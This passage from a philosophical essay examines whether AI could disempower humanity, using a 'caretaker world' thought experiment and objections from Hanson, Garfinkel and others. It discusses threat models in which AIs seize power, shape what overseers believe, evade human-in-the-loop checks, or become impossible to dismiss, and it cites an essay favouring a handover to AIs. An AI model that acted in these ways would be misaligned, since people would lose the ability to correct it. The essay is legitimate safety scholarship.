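
The caretaker world then scores only 0.1, and the loss is enormous. Nussbaum's view is closer to this one, because she denies that plenty of one capability can make up for the lack of another. But multiplying has the odd result that a person today with a modest life and a fair amount of freedom, say W = 0.3 and D = 0.5, scores 0.15 and is better off than anyone in the caretaker world. Few parents would agree if their child had an illness that only the caretakers could cure.

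Migrants' behaviour also suggests that people will give up a say in public decisions in exchange for other things. Most residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners who have no vote there, and many went for the pay. But many can still vote at home and expect to return, so they have given up much less than people in the caretaker world.

I find the adding view more plausible, with a weight well above a tenth. On that view, the loss of self-determination would make the caretaker world clearly worse than an equally comfortable future in which people governed themselves, but not bad enough to be an existential catastrophe.

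### Control as insurance

The other answer treats control as a way to catch mistakes. A railway passenger does not choose the route or drive the train, but is still glad to have an emergency brake. Norbert Wiener, a pioneer in the study of control in machines and animals, gave the reason in a 1960 passage that Nyholm quotes. If we use a machine whose operation we cannot effectively interfere with, he warned, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want.

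Sparrow's worry about locking in an AI's idea of our interests is of this kind, as is much of Carlsmith's case. Carlsmith wants humanity to keep control of its AI systems at least until it is wise enough to understand its choices, which include sharing power with AIs.

Some invented numbers show how much the ability to undo mistakes could be worth. Suppose that each year there is one chance in 1,000 that the caretakers go badly wrong, by drifting away from their original goals, say, or misunderstanding what people need. If nobody can correct them, the chance of disaster within 1,000 years is

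1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If people could notice and undo nine such mistakes in ten, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. But people might use the same power to do harm, as Yampolskiy's passenger does. If there were also a 1 in 500 chance each year that they overruled the caretakers with disastrous results, the chance of disaster over 1,000 years would rise to about 88 per cent. Human control is worth having as insurance only if it prevents more harm than it causes. The reviewer who compares human decisions to those of a ten-year-old clearly doubts that it would.

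The reviewer's doubt is reasonable where the caretakers are known to have an excellent record and people a poor one, but less so when people are first deciding whether to hand over power, because the caretakers have no record yet. People would also have trouble checking that record later if the caretakers supplied most of the facts. Bales observes that AIs could exercise power by shaping what people believe and prefer, and people who had learned their standards from the caretakers would be poor judges of whether the caretakers had gone wrong.

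Insurance therefore explains the fear of the caretaker world better than it explains what is wrong with it. I described the caretakers as kind and rarely mistaken, and if they stay that way forever, people lose little by having no insurance. But nobody in 2150 could be sure that they would, and nobody today could be sure of building caretakers like that. On this view, handing over power permanently is a terrible gamble even if it turns out well.

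### Changing one thing at a time

Four features of the caretaker world might make it objectionable: people cannot leave, never agreed to it, cannot overrule a decision, and cannot end the arrangement. Each case in the table changes one feature and keeps the other three.

| Feature | What changes | What happens to the fishing town |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Anyone may move to a region that the caretakers do not govern. | The harbour closes, but families who want to fish can do so elsewhere. |
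| Consent | Decades earlier, well-informed people voted to put the caretakers in charge. | The harbour closes. |
| Veto | People can overturn any single decision, though they cannot dismiss the caretakers. | The harbour stays open if voters insist. |
| Reversibility | People cannot overturn single decisions, but they can end the caretakers' rule. | The harbour closes unless enough people want to dismiss the caretakers. |

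*Exit* helps individuals most. Sparrow thinks many employees know what it is like to live at someone else's whim, and an employee who can easily find another job has less to fear from a bad boss. A free region would also preserve some human self-government. But leaving might mean giving up a century of healthy life, and the caretakers could still close the border or take over the region whenever they liked. The people who left would have more say in their daily affairs, but Sparrow would still have to call them dominated.

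Consent matters a great deal to Carlsmith. The catastrophe in his argument is disempowerment that humanity did not intend. He says that sharing power with AIs may be the right path if it is one "we *chose*, on purpose", knowing what we were doing and why. He would not be satisfied by a bargain that AIs forced on us after we proved unable to remove them. He thinks the situation would probably be dire by then, because AIs that had seized some power would have reasons to seek more. Sparrow also concedes that in some circumstances we should agree to become an AI's pets, though he says we should see this as a "threat rather than promise".

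Consent can matter even when it doesn't change what people later experience, as it does for the players under Bales's basketball coach. But those players can also leave the team. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because that choice would destroy the freedom that makes choices worth respecting. A vote in 2060 also can't give consent on behalf of a child born in 2150. Consent can protect later generations only if each generation can withdraw it, so the decision must be reversible.

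*Veto* removes the domination, if the veto really works. People would then have something like an excellent civil service, but they might still decide almost nothing. Two worlds could have exactly the same history, with caretakers making every decision and nobody ever objecting, except that in one of them people could have overruled the caretakers at any time. Anyone who thinks that world is better cares about what people are able to do, and does not mind much that they left the decisions to others. Chin and colleagues similarly think that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling the AI systems involved. But control in their sense includes setting new goals, and a veto only lets people block decisions.

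A veto that existed only on paper would be worth much less. Legislators can let a central bank set interest rates without losing control of it, because they understand enough of what it does to change its mandate. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that overseers could not keep control this way over an AI whose abilities greatly exceeded theirs. People can ordinarily reform a bad institution, but if an AI's power comes from its greater ability, changing the rules would not reduce that power. Pettit did not design his theory for this case, and extending it will probably take new theoretical work, according to the paper. Bales mentions a different safeguard, in which AIs that care about people build institutions to restrain those that don't. That could make people much safer, but they would be relying on one group of AIs to protect them from another.

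*Reversibility* matters most, at least for whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe. The Roman Republic sometimes appointed a dictator in an emergency. Romans had little power to overrule him, but his term usually ended within six months. When Caesar became dictator for life, the objection was much stronger, even though he made some good decisions. If people in the caretaker world could restore human government within a generation, they would be dominated in the meantime, but they would not have lost the long-term future. People in 1500 were in that position, since later generations got rid of many of their masters.

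*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way back. It lists some things that could provide one: real rights to decide, the option of replacing the AIs, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

It is hard to define what counts as a way back. Carlsmith notes a problem with Ord's talk of futures that remain open to humanity. In one sense, jumping out of a window is open to Carlsmith, although he is not going to do it. In the same sense, a return to self-government is always open in the caretaker world, because the caretakers could hand back power if they wanted to. For the arrangement to count as reversible, the people themselves must be able to end it, whatever the caretakers prefer.

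People's ability to dismiss their AI caretakers also has to last. After 200 years of excellent care, perhaps nobody would know how to run a hospital, a power station or an election. The law could still let people dismiss the caretakers, but they would know that many of them would die as a result. For the choice to stay real, enough people would have to keep practising skills that nobody needed, and some of them would have to do the work badly for years before they did it well.

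## Does the objection that humans never had control still have force?

Asking people to keep up the skills of government makes sense only if they govern something now. People govern towns and countries, but the critics argue that nobody governs humanity's course through history, so AI cannot take that control from anyone.

Chin and colleagues cite Edward Lee when they mention people who reject talk of losing control altogether. In *Are We In Control?*, a set of slides for a 2022 summer school in Vienna, Lee asked "Are we being annihilated? Or are we evolving?" His 2024 book chapter of the same name is milder. There he asks to what extent humans control the development of technology, which allows that they might control some of it.

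Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, writes in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* that no one ten thousand years ago decided that settled farming would displace hunting and gathering, or that powerful states, slavery and stricter social hierarchies would follow. He thinks no generation gets to choose the future as long as competition is strong or cultures drift at random. He wants people to stop describing the danger from AI as a loss of control over the future, though he admits to being somewhat pedantic. He still thinks AI could lead to a future that is alienating and bad.

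Robin Hanson says the future would not have matched our wishes even without AI. A commenter in an online argument about extinction observed that people 500 years ago had little control over people today, and that this did not put humanity in great danger at the time.

These critics have at least four different objections in mind:

- *Conceptual:* People cannot lose what they never had.
- *Track record:* Humanity survived and prospered without steering, so it does not need to steer.
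- *Drift:* Every generation loses the future to successors with other values, so losing it to AI would be nothing new.
- *Remedy:* If nobody steers, nobody can carry out the prevention that worried people call for.

Someone could accept any of these and reject the rest.

### Losing what nobody had

The conceptual objection fails against all three restated arguments, because people do have their lives, their well-being, and a good deal of property and influence. Garfinkel expects this and offers his own replacements. He suggests that if people handle AI badly, even the most powerful humans might have unusually little influence over their own lives or the world around them, or future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. He compares this with *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have almost as much control over the long-run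 future as hunter-gatherers had, but far less control over their own lives.

Garfinkel's remaining suggestion is that humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control of its future, by coordinating closely and then making some choices permanent, and could miss it. Missing it would be a loss even though people have never had such control, because people can lose a prospect. A 17-year-old girl has never voted, but a government that abolished elections the day before her eighteenth birthday would still have taken something from her. A critic would have to show that humanity could never control its future, and its failure to do so in the past is weak evidence of that. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that Stone Age people could not have coordinated across the world even if they had wanted to, because they lacked the technology.

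One person replied to Garfinkel that AI will take control one way or another, so the years in which people build it are humanity's first and last chance to decide anything. That person accepted that this was less likely to be true than the weaker claim that AI is one opportunity among several. Garfinkel adds that missing an opportunity is bad only if the people who could have taken it would have chosen a better future than the one that comes about anyway.

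### Humanity's record without steering

Lee observes that the technology people fear they cannot control also feeds most of the world's 7.8 billion people and has lifted billions out of poverty. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that these gains partly depended on ignorance, because most people would probably have voted against most of the changes that made us rich if they had foreseen them. The public voted against a nuclear-powered future when it thought it could see that future clearly. If Hanson is right, more control over the future might have left people worse off.

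The record is most impressive on survival. Suppose the risk of human extinction had been 1 in 1,000 in every century. The chance of getting through 3,000 centuries would then have been

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

Humans have survived for 300,000 years, so the risk of extinction from dangers present throughout that time was probably low. But people have never shared the planet with machines more capable than themselves, so this record is no evidence about how dangerous such machines would be.

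When modern humans spread across Europe about 45,000 years ago, Neanderthals too had survived for something like 300,000 years without controlling their future. Within several thousand years they were gone, except for some of their genes in people alive today. Researchers dispute how far modern humans were responsible, but the Neanderthals' long survival was by then no longer a good guide to whether they would keep surviving.

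The objection's force therefore depends on what kept people safe. In *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?*, Bowkis (2025) responds to AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that we have few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Bowkis replies that states and large companies can already do things no individual can, and that people have mostly guided them to human benefit. However, people have done this only by getting one powerful body to act against another, as when governments impose sanctions on an aggressive state or the European Union regulates social media companies.

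People might do the same with AI. Bowkis mentions "debate", in which two equally capable AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Debate could work if an AI can expose its opponent's lie more easily than the opponent can make the judge believe it. The judge must also be able to follow the argument, which might be hard when the systems are very capable.

Past safety is thus some reason for hope about a world with many AIs that people can play off against each other. One reader of Carlsmith's essay on Hanson thinks such a world is likely. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common except being clever, and AIs may not see themselves as a group either. Another reader replied that if the AIs were not reliably aligned, it might make little difference to humans whether they acted as a group. Rival AIs could still harm humans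 without cooperating with each other.

The record on welfare is worse than Lee's summary suggests. Farming spread because it fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers for territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it. Most people stayed poor for thousands of years afterwards. The prosperity Lee describes covers perhaps two of the hundred centuries since farming began. Assadi thinks it might not last, because population could catch up with wealth again once growth reaches its limits.

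Anyone who relies on those two good centuries also has to explain why people did well in them. If firms and governments looked after people because they needed their labor, that gives us no reason to expect people to keep doing well once machines can do the work instead.

The historical record is least useful on resources and influence. Humans have owned everything there was to own because nobody else was trying to, so the record doesn't help predict what would happen if somebody else tried.

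### Successors with other values

Hanson made his argument about unfamiliar descendants more than a decade ago, in reply to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, early writers on AI risk. They had warned of machines so much better than humans at manufacturing, science and strategy that humans would have nothing to offer them. In his reply, reposted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import”*, Hanson replaced "AI" with "descendants" in their warning and thought it made just as much sense. He argued that human abilities and values are changing faster while people live as long as ever or longer, so people increasingly share the world with younger ones who are more powerful and want different things.

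He thinks past trends suggest that within a century or so, technology and the economy will change more than 50 times faster than they do now, and that culture will keep pace. Someone who lived for 80 years would then see about as much change as 4,000 years would bring at today's rate.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson goes further and calls AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "gene" to mean anything in us that shapes how we and our descendants behave, and says that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been cultural. He argues that because people are now giving AIs a taste for things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, AIs will inherit our genes and pass them on. He compares wanting to stop AI to wanting to keep everybody on Earth because people living in space might one day outnumber those at home.

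The comparison works if AIs resemble space settlers, who would be people with human children. A reader of Hanson's 2012 reply pointed out that we could also call a computer virus or the design of a nuclear weapon our child. Somebody would still have to show that AIs are like children in the ways that matter. Another reader thought that human generations had disagreed about comparatively small things, such as which god to believe in, whereas turning the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware would be new.

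The drift that took control from earlier generations gives little reassurance about human survival. Our ancestors lost control of the future to us by dying, and few generations have had both the power and the wish to exterminate their predecessors. Hanson partly agrees. He says a single AI that suddenly improved itself and conquered the world would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans than a whole world of gradually changing successors. He adds that even in the gradual case, older people's hopes of living peacefully off their savings would be "far from assured". His forecast of faster change is therefore a reason to expect more danger than past generations faced.

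Carlsmith separates the problem of making the future good from the problem of keeping AIs from killing everyone, and value drift bears mainly on the first. Pointing to drift is a reasonable answer to someone who predicts that people in 2300 will live badly because their values will be strange to us, since those people may be happy with their values. But drift doesn't make hunger any less bad for the person who is hungry, and some changes in values matter more than others. Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, reports a debate in which Hanson's opponent said she would not mind coming to like different foods, but would mind ceasing to care whether she ate food she liked. Asked for a change that worried her, she suggested AIs that want only profit. Hanson replied that people already want profit. They do, but most people want it in order to buy other things, and her example was AIs that want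 nothing else.

The drift objection is much stronger against claims about resources and influence. Every generation's share of the world eventually falls to nothing, as it will for people born before 1960. Similarly, if people in 1500 had little say in how we live, we will probably have little say in how people live in 2500, whether or not we build AI. Anyone who claims that AI will take away our influence over the next thousand years must therefore subtract the influence we would have lost anyway.

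A future we can't influence can still go well or badly. Garfinkel distinguishes whether the outcome will be worse from whether we will have less freedom to choose it. He thinks AI could turn out much worse by our standards than farming did by the standards of hunter-gatherers, although neither change was under anyone's control.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) uses value drift to argue for giving AIs most big decisions. The essay argues that later generations come to run society without anyone deliberately handing it to them, and that values will shift a great deal whoever is in charge. But it asks for strong evidence, before the handover, that the AIs are not scheming and that they make good decisions when less is at stake. Its author worries about AIs that have no moral aims and only maximise profit. Those AIs would also be successors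 with different values, so succession alone cannot make a handover acceptable.

### Who would carry out the prevention?

Hanson wrote in 2012 that building only AIs with good values would require either every team in the world to agree on those values, or the first team to succeed to adopt them and then stop all the others. He doubted this was possible, and disliked the concentration of power that even attempting it would require. He called people who want central control over how values change "value totalitarians", though he conceded that their approach deserved to be among the options. Aligning AI would not satisfy such people either, because society's values would keep drifting, and faster, even if AIs were as well aligned as humans are, according to a comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*. According to the same comment, Hanson would rather accept some drift than the measures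 needed to stop it, which might keep humanity from settling other stars for a billion years.

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee raises more practical doubts. He says that privacy laws have mostly produced small print and annoying pop-ups, and that outlawing particular technologies won't work. He expects little from rules that keep a human in the loop, because AIs are good at influencing the human. Garfinkel mentions the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union refused. He attributes the failure far more to politics than to how engineers designed the bombs.

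Assadi gives the remedy objection a more exact form. He describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Three things could prevent it: a world government, strong cooperation among many states, or weapons and defences that so favour the defender that each community can ignore its competitors. If such a future is unavoidable without any of them, then

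P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given that) × P(no strong defence, given both)

Someone who thinks each is 70 per cent likely to be missing should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 34 per cent. For that minimum to fall below 5 per cent, they would have to think each of the three had about a 63 per cent chance of existing if the others did not. Assadi does not argue for particular numbers and leaves open how bad such a future would be.

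None of this reduces the danger. If nobody can stop a river from flooding, the people downstream are in more danger, and they have a reason to move. The remedy objection counts against arguing directly from "this would be a catastrophe" to "so the world should agree to prevent it". It also counts against remedies that could be as bad as the catastrophe, which is why Hanson brings up the concentration of power.

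However, Hanson's other worries are in tension with this objection. He fears that the world may vote to stop AI, then the next big technology, until progress halts, and he blames public fear for holding back nuclear energy and genetic engineering. If he is right, people can block a technology when enough of them fear it. Blocking is easier than steering, because people who want very different futures can all vote against the same one, but blocking is enough to prevent some dangers.

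The amount of coordination people would need depends on the danger. A single reckless developer might threaten everyone's survival, so a ban would have to cover nearly the whole world. Each country could do much more on its own to protect welfare, by taxing machines and supporting its citizens. People would probably find it hardest to protect their resources and influence, because AIs could move wealth to whichever country treated them best, and a country that held its AIs back would fall behind its rivals.

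### How the objections fare

The table gives the result of testing each objection against each restated argument.

| Objection | Survival | Welfare | Resources and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Fails, because people are alive now. | Fails, because people's lives can get worse. | Fails, because people own things and affect outcomes now. |
| Track record | Depends on whether AI removes what kept people safe, such as the lack of a more capable rival. | Depends on whether institutions will look after people they do not need. Most of the record before 1800 is poor. | Weak, because people have never had a rival for ownership. |
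| Drift | Weak, because past successors let their elders die naturally. | Some force against claims that later people will live badly by our standards, but none against claims of hunger or misery. | Strong against claims about shares and distant influence, but weak if AIs seize what living people own. |
| Remedy | Leaves the danger as it is. Prevention would have to cover nearly every developer. | Leaves the danger as it is. Single countries could prevent much of the harm. | Leaves the danger as it is. Competition makes prevention hardest here. |

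### Control in degrees

Chin and colleagues reject the assumption, made in the argument so far, that humanity either controls its future or does not. They think that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and that people can lose it at a less important level while keeping it at a higher one. Lee's picture of technology also allows for degrees of control. He asks whether controlling technology is like driving on a network of roads, or like driving while the map keeps changing and every turn changes the terrain. The second kind of driving is difficult, but the driver still affects where the car goes.

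People have occasionally exercised control on a worldwide scale. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning badly every spring. The cause was a group of chemicals, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. Two years later about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. When new measurements showed that this was not enough, they agreed to phase out CFCs. They restricted trade with countries that stayed outside the treaty and paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. Eventually every member state of the United Nations joined.

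In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040.

The international effort to limit CFCs meets Chin and colleagues' definition of control. The goal was attainable but far from inevitable, and governments kept measuring, deciding and intervening until they were close to reaching it. The effort also counters Lee's complaint that 7.8 billion people cannot control anything together, because a few hundred officials, scientists and company managers did most of the work on behalf of governments that billions of people recognised. It gave the world some control over its atmosphere, although the firms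 that made CFCs lost control of part of their business.

Assadi gives smaller examples of human choice prevailing over competitive pressure. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and would help them compete, and some constitutions and religions have shaped societies for centuries. He cautions that this may reflect an unusually rich and fast-changing period, in which competition has had little time to eliminate practices that put societies at a disadvantage.

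If control comes in degrees, the conceptual objection is false as it stands, because humanity has had some control and could lose it. Chin and colleagues add that AI systems far less capable than a superintelligence could cause people to lose some control, and that enough disruption could do this without any AI gaining control.

The reply concedes a lot, though. Suppose that full control scores 1 and humanity has managed 0.05. Then AI can take away at most 0.05, which doesn't sound like a catastrophe. To call it one, you have to argue that this small amount of control protects something valuable or would have grown. The ozone treaty did protect something valuable, by preventing many cancers that CFCs would have caused. The history of the last ten thousand years only weakly supports the forecast that control will grow.

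The ozone treaty was also an easy case. A handful of large companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were fairly cheap, and few people felt worse off without CFCs. Governments agreed in 1992 to limit greenhouse gases too, but global annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. AI looks more like fossil fuels, because the countries and companies that hold back expect to lose out.

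The reply also makes it harder to speak of humanity as the loser. If control always belongs to somebody in particular, anyone who warns of losing it should be able to say whose control is at stake. An American president has a good deal of control to lose, while a subsistence farmer under a dictatorship has almost none over public affairs now and might even gain some if AIs ran things better. But both could lose their lives and livelihoods.

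### The objector's best answer

A critic could accept all of this and say that the restated arguments are easier to attack because their claims are more definite. It was hard to deny that humanity might "lose control", because powerful AIs would surely change who decides a great many things. A defender of these arguments must now claim that AIs will kill nearly everyone, that nothing will replace the protections people get from being needed, or that AIs will take almost everything and use it badly.

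Hanson disputes the claim about killing. He argues that an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to overwhelm all of humanity and every other AI, and would have to acquire that wish suddenly, since people frequently monitor and test AI agents. He wrote this in 2023, when AIs did far less work on their own than they do now, and his estimate that they were at least decades from replacing humans on most job tasks looks less plausible than it did then. It is still unclear whether several AIs would obstruct one another.

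In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) says he thinks we can reasonably doubt three strong claims in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The first is that joy and happiness are so rare among possible minds that AIs are unlikely to have them. The second is that we can learn nothing about what an AI will want later from how people train it. The third is that people can influence AIs only early on. Hanson replies that there might instead be a long period in which people see how AIs behave and reward them accordingly. He also objects that the book's argument proves too much, because if we divide all future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them", the same reasoning implies that any changed and more powerful "them" will kill "us", whether or not they are machines.

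Yudkowsky and Soares argue from examples such as sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories that people enjoy because evolution gave them a taste for sugar. They say nobody could have predicted this. A commenter on Hanson's essay thinks we could have, because evolution gave us crude detectors for useful things, and we should expect new things that resemble the useful ones to set off those detectors. If so, engineers might predict some of the ways an AI's training will go wrong. Another commenter was doubtful, because poetry, monasteries and the peacock's tail are much harder to foresee.

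Of Hanson's three doubts, the one about early influence matters most for survival. Dog breeders bred from the friendly animals for thousands of years and got rid of those that bit people, without needing a theory of what wolves would want. If AIs become more powerful slowly and people can go on correcting them, Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of death is unjustified. But the breeders always had control over their animals, and the people who correct an AI would have to notice its faults while they could still stop it.

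The defender needs only one of the restated arguments to be right. Suppose the objector gives AIs a 5 per cent chance of killing nearly everyone, a 10 per cent chance of leaving most people in lasting misery, and a 20 per cent chance of permanently taking almost everything and using it badly. These outcomes can overlap, since people who have lost everything may also be miserable, so the chance of at least one is between 20 and 35 per cent. To bring that below 1 per cent, the objector would need to show that each outcome has less than a 1 per cent chance, using evidence about how AIs behave and what governments will do. Pointing out that nobody chose the shift to farming would not lower any of these chances.
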